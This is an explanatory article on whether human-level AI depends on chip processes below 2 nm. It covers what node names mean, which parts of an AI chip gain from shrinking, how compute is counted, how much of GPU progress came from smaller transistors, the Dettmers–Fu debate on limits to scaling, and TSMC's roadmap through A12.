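# Does human-level AI need chips below 2 nm? Process shrinks, compute requirements and AI timelines

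## What is a 2 nm chip, and why might human-level AI depend on smaller ones?

A computer chip is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, microscopic switches that turn electric current on and off. The transistors are wired together to do arithmetic and store the results. Manufacturers have been shrinking transistors since the 1960s, and they name each generation of manufacturing technology after a smaller number of nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The newest generation in mass production is called "2 nm". TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began mass-producing its version, N2, in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

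Modern AI uses an enormous amount of arithmetic, and it has improved as developers have used more. Human-level AI might therefore require transistors smaller than today's. Assessing that possibility requires knowing what "2 nm" refers to, which parts of an AI chip improve when transistors shrink, how engineers count computation, and what "human-level" means.

### Transistors and process nodes

A transistor has two terminals, the source and the drain, with a short channel of silicon between them. Current flows through the channel only when there is a voltage on a third terminal, the gate, which sits against it. To switch, the transistor has to fill or empty a small store of electric charge. Each switch takes a time proportional to CV/I and an energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (the charge needed per volt), V is the supply voltage and I is the current the transistor can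 deliver. A smaller transistor has a smaller C, so it switches faster and uses less energy, and more of them fit on the same silicon. According to TechSpot, a 1995 Intel Pentium with about 3 million transistors gave off 12 watts of heat, while a 2006 Intel Celeron with about 290 million gave off 30 watts.

A process node is one generation of the machines, materials and design rules that determine how small a chip's features can be and how close together they can be placed. The number in its name used to be a measurement. *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article by Samuel Moore, explains that it once matched both the gate length (the distance from source to drain) and the metal half-pitch (half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next), which were about equal. Each generation cut that length by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and so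 doubled transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre.

The two lengths began to differ in the mid-1990s. Transistors from the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates, and Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch. Moore gives an engineering reason: chipmakers shortened gates faster than other features to gain speed, then found ways to improve transistors without shortening the gates much further. EDACafe (2020) reports that the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecasting effort, blamed marketing pressure. Both probably played a part. In 2019 TSMC's research chief, Philip Wong, told a conference that the numbers were now "like car model numbers", according to AnandTech's live notes, *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 2*.

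The real dimensions are much larger than the labels. In TSMC's first "3 nm" process, the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, is 45 nm. In N3E, the version meant for most customers, it is 48 nm, and the closest wires run 23 nm apart, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). For the 2 nm class, Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists figures from the Belgian research centre imec. The gate pitch is about 48 nm, and a standard block of logic is 132 nm high with room for six wires, which works out at 22 nm per wire.

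Gate lengths are harder to find. *IEDM 2022* (Jones, 2023), a review of TSMC's papers on N3, criticizes the company's reluctance to publish dimensions. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* gives a gate length of 15 nm for "7-nanometer" transistors, while TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* gives about 20 nm for a typical gate. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) projected that gates would stop shrinking at around 12 nm, because a shorter gate loses control of the current beneath it. The gates at N3 and N2 are therefore probably between 12 and 20 nm long.

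TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, has a little over 1.15 times the transistor density of its 3 nm generation, along with either 15% more speed or 30% less power, according to a company conference paper quoted by the chip journalist LaPedus. If the labels were lengths, the density would be (3/2)², or 2.25, times as high. Much of the benefit comes from a new transistor shape. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* explains that N2's channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate, which reduces leakage.

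The labels do not even rank processes from different companies. Intel's 18A, nominally 1.8 nm, has a gate pitch of 50 nm, wider than that of TSMC's older N3. Intel introduced a laptop processor built on 18A in January 2026, so chips "below 2 nm" are already on sale if the label is taken literally. The phrase is useful only if it means the generations after the current 2 nm class, which at TSMC begin with A16 ("1.6 nm").

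### The parts of an AI chip

The product sold as an AI chip is a package holding several pieces of silicon. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point, and analysts measure the world's AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

The logic die does the arithmetic. It also carries a small, fast working memory, SRAM, which normally uses six transistors for each bit. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die hold the AI model and feed it to the logic die. HBM is a type of DRAM, which instead stores each bit as charge in a capacitor accessed through a single transistor. Advanced packaging connects the logic die to the HBM. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies HBM as the most expensive component and as perhaps the tightest constraint on production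 in late 2025.

A new process node improves only part of the logic die, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse found that the memory cell in N3E is identical to the one in the 5 nm generation, and Jones gives its area as 0.021 square micrometres. Two years later, when TSMC and Intel presented their densest SRAM at N2 and 18A, the cell again measured 0.021, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025). HBM doesn't benefit directly from a finer logic process, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it with their own memory processes. Packaging also advances separately, and it gives designers another way to add transistors, by putting more dies in the package. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Move To 2nm?*, David Fried of the equipment maker Lam Research expects "only a few parts" of these systems to use the most advanced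 node.

AI chips also tend to move to new nodes late. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the GB200, on a process called "4 nm" that belongs to the 5 nm family, according to an article on SemiWiki. The first 2 nm products were for phones and laptops, and TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* notes that none was an AI data-centre chip. A designer still using the 5 nm family can move through two existing generations before needing anything beyond N2.

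### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Multiplying three inputs by a weight each and adding the results takes three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists mostly of such sums. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

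FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. An H100 can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a numerical precision of 16 bits, meaning that each number takes up 16 bits. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Real programs run below a chip's peak speed, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful 16-bit operations each second.

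Training compute is the total number of operations that go into creating a model. For language models, which learn from text in word fragments called tokens, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass starts from the model's error and calculates how that error would change with the parameter and with the value. Each of these two calculations takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, and for models that use only part of their network on each token, it should count only the parameters in use.

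Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, this would take about 475 years on one H100, or 17 days on ten thousand of them.

Inference compute is the arithmetic needed to run a trained model. There is no backward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. For the same model, that is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. In theory, one H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in half a second, but in practice memory is also a constraint. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 200 gigabytes, which is more than a single H100 can hold, and the chips must repeatedly fetch the parameters from HBM as they generate the answer.

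### Where a smaller process enters the sum

The amount of computing that a developer can bring to bear is a product of four factors:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × utilisation × algorithmic gain

Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic gain measures progress in methods and data. If techniques from a reference year needed 10 FLOP for a result that today's techniques reach with 1, the gain is 10. Effective compute is the number of physical operations multiplied by this gain. It equals the computation that the older techniques would have needed for the same result.

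Epoch AI gives the H100's release price as $34,000, and finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. An H100 running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for four years performs about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or 3.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. A developer who spends $1 billion on these chips and runs them at 40% utilization gets about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over their working life. An algorithmic gain of 10 makes that equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This estimate excludes the cost of buildings, networking and electricity.

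A process shrink can improve price-performance by fitting more and faster transistors on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. The effect depends just as much on the wafer's price. If density rises by 15% and the wafer also costs 15% more, each transistor costs the same as before. Price-performance also improves for other reasons, such as better chip designs and lower numerical precision, so its growth doesn't measure the contribution of shrinking alone.

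The other route is energy efficiency, the computation obtained per joule of electricity. It has no term in the identity because it sets an upper limit. However much money a developer has, its chips cannot perform more operations than the energy supplied multiplied by the operations per joule. A one-gigawatt site can power at most about a million chips that draw 1,000 watts each, and fewer once cooling is included. A process that cut the power of the whole package by 30% would let the same site do 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much work. The actual gain is smaller because the saving applies to the logic die but not to the HBM.

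Spending, algorithmic gain and utilisation do not depend directly on transistor size. However, a shrink can lower utilisation, because faster logic spends more of its time waiting for data if memory stays the same.

### Three tests of human-level AI

Whether human-level AI needs chips below 2 nm can depend on how it is defined, and people disagree about the definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, had arrived with OpenAI's Astra model, which he said was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If he was right, those chips, which belong to the 5 nm family, were enough. However, Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a benchmark he did not mention in September. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen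 Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) compares his claim with a widely cited definition that requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI has not met that standard.

Three tests of rising strictness make the term more definite:

1. **Paid remote work.** The system can take on the jobs that people do for pay at a computer, carry them through from brief to delivery, and produce work that a client would accept from a competent professional.
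2. **Replacing the best AI researchers.** A leading laboratory could hand the work of its strongest human researchers to the system and lose nothing.
3. **Beating experts at virtually all tasks.** The system outperforms the top human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

The tests are listed in order of difficulty, but a system could pass them out of order. It might become a superb AI researcher while remaining a poor bookkeeper, and so pass the second test before the first. The second test is especially relevant to chips because a system that passes it can speed up algorithmic progress, and with it one of the four factors in the identity. All three tests measure ability regardless of price. A system that did a bookkeeper's job for $10,000 an hour would show that the job can be automated, but it would be too expensive to use.

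### Necessity and timing

"Does human-level AI need chips below 2 nm?" can mean two things. One is whether people could train and run human-level AI on a practical number of chips from N2 or earlier processes, using methods they are likely to find. The other is how much sooner human-level AI would arrive if chip processes kept shrinking than if they stopped.

The factors in the identity multiply, so more of one can make up for less of another. For example, a developer whose chips give half the computation per dollar can buy twice as many. Anyone who argues that smaller transistors are indispensable therefore has to show either that the other factors will hit limits first or that the work can't be divided among more chips. The other factors would hit limits if money or electricity ran out, memory stayed scarce, or algorithms stopped improving. Dividing the work is possible in a data centre,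 which can spread a model over thousands of chips, but not in a robot that has to carry its whole computer and battery. If human-level AI had to run on such a robot, buying more chips could not make up for low computation per watt.

Even if developers can reach human-level AI without smaller transistors, further shrinking may still save them years. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-level AI requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that shrinking multiplies effective compute by 1.3 a year. If all factors together, including shrinking, multiply it by 10 a year, the target is three years away, and an end to shrinking would add less than five months. If together they only double it each year, the target is ten years away, and an end to shrinking would add six years, a delay about sixteen times as long.

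## How much of the growth in AI computing came from smaller transistors?

The peak speed of a single Nvidia chip on AI work rose about a thousandfold in a decade. Nvidia calls the trend "Huang's Law", after its chief executive. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by the company's chief scientist, compared the K20X of 2012, which could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which can perform 4,000 trillion. He split the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000:

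| Source of the gain | What changed | Factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | From 32 bits per number to 16, then 8 | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | One instruction does a block of arithmetic | 12.5 | 37% |
| Process | From "28 nm" to "5 nm" | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | The chip skips some zeros | 2 | 10% |

The shares are logarithmic because the factors multiply. Log 2.5 is 13% of log 1,000, so by Dally's account smaller transistors contributed about an eighth of the growth.

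### Fewer bits and larger instructions

Scientific programs usually store numbers in 32 or 64 bits. Neural networks can use fewer because each output is a sum of many products, so small rounding errors tend to cancel out. Shorter numbers need much smaller circuits. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the number of digits in each leaves about a quarter of the work. In the 45 nm process Dally used for his examples, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiplication. A 16-bit one takes up 1,640 square micrometres and uses 1.1 picojoules, and an 8-bit whole-number multiplier takes up 282 square micrometres and uses 0.2 picojoules.

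The rest of the chip gains less from lower precision. A wire or memory can deliver two 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to deliver one 32-bit number, and designers include enough multipliers to keep up. Finished chips therefore roughly double their speed with each halving of precision, so going from 32 bits to 8 should give a factor of 4. Dally's factor of 16 matches the gain in the multiplier circuits alone, so the split between his first two factors is somewhat arbitrary, though this doesn't affect their product.

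The second factor comes from doing more arithmetic with each instruction. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. In Dally's figures, this overhead uses 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5, so about 95% of the energy is overhead. Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small blocks of numbers (matrices) with one instruction. The arithmetic in that instruction uses 110 picojoules, as much as 73 separate multiply-adds, but the chip uses the 30 picojoules of overhead only once. The total for each multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 1.9. Since a chip can get rid of only so much heat, using less energy per operation lets it do more operations per second.

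Matrix instructions also reuse data. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiply-adds but only 32 input numbers, each of which the circuit uses four times. Reuse matters because fetching a number often takes more energy than multiplying it. According to Dally, reading 32 bits takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic units and 640 picojoules from DRAM. The DRAM read uses about 170 times as much energy as a 32-bit multiplication.

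Sparsity is the least dependable of the four. Developers can often set many of a network's parameters to zero with little loss of accuracy. If at least two in every group of four are zero, an H100 can skip them and double its peak speed. Models without that pattern get no benefit, and the usual H100 figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s excludes sparsity. Without sparsity, the H100's peak speed at 16 bits is about 250 times the K20X's.

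### Larger dies, more power and more transistors

Part of the thousandfold gain came from larger chips and higher power use, neither of which appeared in Dally's 2023 list. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) updates the list for Nvidia's B200 and gives a 5,000-fold gain in speed over 12 years. Number formats now account for a factor of 32, because the B200 can use 4-bit numbers, and process improvements for a factor of 3. The update also adds a factor of 2 for die size, because the B200 joins two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold over the same period, which implies that power draw rose fourfold.

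The factor for process also looks too low. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, about 11 times as many on a die only about one and a half times as large. Tensor cores were a design idea, but they take up space on the chip, and denser transistors freed most of that space.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI seemed to reach the opposite conclusion from Dally. In the statistical model in their paper *Predicting GPU Performance*, transistor size and the number of processor cores explained almost all the progress in GPUs, the graphics processors that Nvidia adapted for AI. They used the model to forecast when GPU performance would level off.

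The two accounts measure different things. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu looked at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or FP32, which doesn't use tensor cores. Its peak speed is simple to calculate:

peak FP32 speed = cores × clock rate × 2

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition that each core can do in every clock cycle. Smaller transistors let designers fit more cores and run them faster, so a model that includes transistor size and core count would almost inevitably explain most of the result. The K20X has 2,688 cores running at 0.73 billion cycles per second, which gives 3.9 trillion FLOP/s. The H100 has 16,896 cores running at up to 1.98 billion cycles per second, which gives 67 trillion FLOP/s, a 17-fold increase. With tensor cores, 8-bit numbers and sparsity, the H100 reaches 4,000 trillion, about 60 times its FP32 speed. Multiplying 17 by 60 gives roughly Dally's 1,000.

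A later Epoch AI study of 47 AI chips, which ALLPCB summarises, found much the same. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, growing about 20-fold in a decade. 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was about 10 times as fast as FP32.

The factor of 17 is a generous upper limit on what shrinking contributed directly, because the H100 also has a larger die than the K20X and draws about three times the power. On a logarithmic scale, that factor is 41% of the growth. The true share is therefore between Dally's 13% and about 40%, depending on how much of the gain from tensor cores is attributed to the transistors they are made of.

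### Recent trends per chip, per watt and per dollar

Smaller transistors have contributed an even smaller share of the growth since 2022. Nvidia's last three widely used generations are useful to compare because only the first of the two steps between them included a move to a new process family. The speeds below are peak 8-bit figures with sparsity, taken from Dally's talks and an earlier set of his slides hosted by the ACM, a computing society. The B200's power rating comes from Nvidia's specifications.

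| Chip | Process family | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 1,248 | 400 | 3.1 |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm | 4,000 | 700 | 5.7 |
| B200 (2024) | 5 nm | 10,000 | 1,000–1,200 | 8–10 |

Energy efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.8 from the A100 to the H100, and by 1.5 to 1.8 from the H100 to the B200. In the second step, Nvidia got most of a normal generation's efficiency improvement without a new family of transistors. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 but has two dies, so each die is only about 1.25 times as fast.

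Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Neither lower precision nor a smaller process explains the doubling, which leaves better design and lower prices relative to performance. Epoch AI measures performance by "Total Processing Performance", a quantity from US export rules that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores the same. Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell are also made on processes from the same family.

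Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth, and everything that makes computing cheaper, including smaller transistors, accounts for 22%.

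### Why operations per second understate the progress

Peak speed is a poor guide to how much work a chip can do when it runs a finished model. The amount of work also depends on how many people are using the chip at once. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports results for Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published on 23 November 2026. With 1,536 requests running together, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804, or 161 per user.

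Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) illustrates the underlying trade-off by modeling Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 connected Blackwell chips. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and save intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. They use each parameter they fetch from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits this stage. In the second stage, decoding, the chips write the answer one token at a time. They must read the parameters and the cache again for every token, so this stage is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives from memory.

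Suppose the rack handles B requests together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Epoch AI's idealised totals for the batch are:

arithmetic time ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Reading the 500 gigabytes of parameters a thousand times, once per output token, takes 869 milliseconds, and all the requests share those reads. The chips can calculate and fetch data simultaneously, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two. With 100 requests, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and memory takes 919, so the arithmetic units are idle 84% of the time and doubling their speed would not shorten the batch time. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 requests.

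AI agents make memory even more important because their prompts grow as they work through a long task, adding the files they have read and the results of their earlier actions. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that these long histories strain HBM capacity and force operators to move part of the cache to slower storage.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li of Epoch AI designed to capture such differences. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s. Li models how much of a fixed set of agent tasks each chip could serve and expresses the result as a multiple of Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell chip. Nexithon Technologies reports that one GB300 can do about 25 times as much of this work as an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The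 connections between chips also matter, since a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a closely related B300 in a group of eight.

A rough calculation with the figures from Epoch AI's Kimi example shows how the gap can become so large. A request with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters take up 500 of them, which leaves room for about 31 such requests, or 4 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 4,500 requests, or 63 per chip, after loading one copy of the model. Memory capacity alone lets the newer chip hold about 16 times as many requests, even though both chips are made on processes in the 5 nm family.

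The same effect shows up in the world's total stock of chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with sales data and found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These modelled figures cover one type of work and depend on the choice of model. In May, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run Kimi K2.6 was growing 3.4-fold a year, in line with computing speed. That estimate assumed racks of 72 Blackwell chips throughout, so it probably missed the benefit of replacing older, smaller groups of chips.

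### Are the other gains used up?

If shrinking transistors contributed so little, stopping might not matter much, provided that the other sources of progress continue. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI whose work on low-precision arithmetic is widely used, thinks they will not. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) makes three connected arguments.

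Useful computation requires both arithmetic and moving data, and Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, so memory takes up a larger share of the total. A manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip than it does today, but memory could not supply them with data fast enough. If Dettmers is right, processes below 2 nm would ease the limit on arithmetic, which matters less than the limit on memory.

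He also argues that GPUs reached their best performance for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Below 4 bits, he expects trade-offs between memory use and speed rather than clear gains. Better connections within racks and data centres can still help, but he expects these gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

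His last argument is about cost. Steady improvements in AI require exponentially growing computation. While GPUs also improved exponentially, developers could pay for this with roughly linear growth in spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 he concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dally's numbers support part of this. The two largest sources of the thousandfold gain, smaller number formats and lower instruction overhead, cannot contribute as much again. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 32. Only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit, and if both worked perfectly and gave the usual doubling, they would add a factor of 4. Instruction overhead is down to about 16% of the energy in Nvidia's 8-bit matrix instructions, so eliminating it would save only that much energy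 per operation.

Dally himself was more optimistic in 2024, when he forecast another 10-fold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Nvidia has built a test chip on a 5 nm process that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with 5.7 trillion for the H100. It uses 4-bit numbers in groups of 16 to 64, and each group shares a scale factor, which preserves accuracy when some groups contain much larger values than others. The comparison favours the test chip, which has an area of only 0.153 square millimetres and reached this efficiency at a very low voltage, where circuits run slowly. Even so, the result suggests that the 5 nm family has not reached its efficiency limit.

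Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers a week later in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste much of the hardware they already have and could gain another order of magnitude by designing software and hardware together. He estimates that utilisation was about 20% in the training of recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and is often in single digits when models are running. He also argues that today's models don't yet show what the newest chips can do, because developers trained them on older ones. He repeated this point when he debated Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

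Fu's figure for training leaves room for improvement. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double each chip's useful output. Getting the same benefit from energy savings alone would take two successive process generations that each cut the whole package's power by 30%.

Fu's figure for running models is harder to interpret. In the Kimi example, a rack with 30 requests uses about 5% of its arithmetic capacity even with perfect software, because memory can't supply data fast enough. Much of the unused capacity in Fu's figure therefore reflects the same memory problem that Dettmers describes. Operators can recover some of it by serving more requests together or by using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2.

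There is also evidence of waste. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs and found that the systems achieved 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed but only 30% of their theoretical memory bandwidth, a figure that includes delays between chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a November 2026 test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on a server with eight B300s. When the server relied on HBM alone, 60% of its prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the session. Saving old context on shared flash drives increased output per chip-hour 3.7-fold on the same hardware. WEKA sells that kind of storage and presumably chose a workload that suits it, but such a large gain, a year after Dettmers's essay, is hard to reconcile with infrastructure being close to optimal.

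Evidence from 2026 also contradicts Dettmers on several other points. Price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023 on a measure that excludes gains from lower precision, so it did not peak in 2018. Memory bandwidth is also no longer falling behind computing speed. Epoch AI estimated in May that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their computing speed 3.4-fold, because manufacturers had added more and faster HBM to relieve the bottleneck.

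Scaling has continued through the first of his one or two years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Models have kept improving too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, which was above the trend and beat the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

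Astra's score is consistent with Fu's point about lag, since Huang says Astra was trained on Blackwell chips. But better algorithms or the growing use of AI in AI research could also have produced the rise. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score "just one data point".

Dettmers's argument about cost holds up better than his dates. Spending on frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year. If computation stopped getting cheaper, spending would have to grow 5-fold a year to keep training compute on its current path, and after three years developers would be spending about three times as much as on the present trend. His claim that Blackwell was essentially the last generation of significant GPU improvement is still open because, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia has only recently started shipping its successor, Rubin.

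## What will processes below 2 nm add, and where does shrinking end?

A14 ("1.4 nm"), which TSMC plans to put into production in 2028, will be its first process after N2 to shrink the transistors substantially. A16 comes sooner, but it changes the power wiring far more than the transistors, and TSMC counts it as part of the 2 nm family. A12 ("1.2 nm"), due in 2029, will combine A14's smaller features with a second version of A16's power wiring.

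### What TSMC promises by 2029

Most of the figures below come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and other company statements. N2P is an improved version of N2 that TSMC thinks could account for most orders. The company has published very little about A12. The one figure available, 2.3 times the energy efficiency of the 3 nm process N3P, comes from a TSMC forum in Munich that the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026).

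| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density | SRAM, megabits per mm² | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.15× | 37.4 (2 nm test chip) | N2 began in late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.10× | no figure | late 2026 to 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | about 1.2× | 48 | 2028 |
| A12 | N3P | no figure | 2.3× the efficiency | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

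A designer who moves from N2 to A14 can either run a chip 10–15% faster at the same power, run it at the same speed on 25–30% less power, or choose something in between. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports a smaller power saving of 23% over N2P, the best version of the older process.

According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), TSMC's "chip density" refers to a hypothetical die that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. Analogue circuits handle continuous signals, such as those on links to other chips. A14 packs logic 1.23 times as densely as N2, and SRAM about 1.28 times. The whole die becomes only 1.2 times as dense, which implies that the analogue circuits shrink by only about 4%.

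A16's date depends on what counts as production. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) summarizes TSMC's paper, which puts mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told reporters that the process would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would begin in 2027, when customers want it. IT之家 expects the first A16 chips, Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, about a year after production starts.

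TSMC's rivals promise gains of similar size. Intel's 18A-P, an update of its 18A process, gives 9% more performance at the same power or over 18% better energy efficiency. Intel's next-generation process, 14A, is due in 2027 or 2028. Samsung began making 2 nm chips in 2025 and plans a 1.4 nm process for 2029 (권, 2026, *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*).

None of these steps comes close to doubling density, as each generation once did. They may not make transistors cheaper either. IT之家 reports that wafer prices are expected to rise by up to 20% next year. If A14 wafers cost 20% more than N2 wafers, the higher price would cancel the gain in density, and buyers would gain only speed or power efficiency.

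### Better gates, wiring from behind and stacked transistors

Three changes in design account for most of the gains on the roadmap and the hopes beyond it.

The first is the **gate-all-around transistor**. In older flat transistors, the gate touched the channel on one side. As channels got shorter, the drain's voltage began to influence the far end of the channel, and current leaked through when the transistor was supposed to be off. From about 2011, chipmakers stood the channel up as a thin fin, with the gate on three sides. In N2, the gate surrounds each stacked sheet on all four sides. This tighter control lets engineers shorten the channel a little further or lower the voltage. Designers can also make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, which a fin of fixed height doesn't allow. A14 uses a second generation of the same design.

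**Backside power delivery** is the main new feature of A16. A conventional chip has all its wires on the front, where thick power lines take up space needed for thin signal lines. Voltage drops as current passes through a dozen or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors, a problem called IR drop (current times resistance). Designers compensate with a higher supply voltage, which wastes power. 황 (2026) explains in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* that TSMC moves the power network to the back of the chip and runs vertical contacts up to each transistor's source and drain. This leaves the gates and the size of the standard logic blocks almost unchanged.

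Tom's Hardware describes A16 as essentially N2P with backside power. Moving the power lines to the back frees space on the front, which accounts for most of A16's density gain of up to 10%. Intel introduced backside power first, in its 18A chips. Samsung measured 8% more speed or 15% less power from the same change, close to TSMC's figures for A16, which suggests that most of A16's benefit comes from the wiring. The technique adds design work and cost, and it helps large, power-hungry chips most, so its main use is in AI chips.

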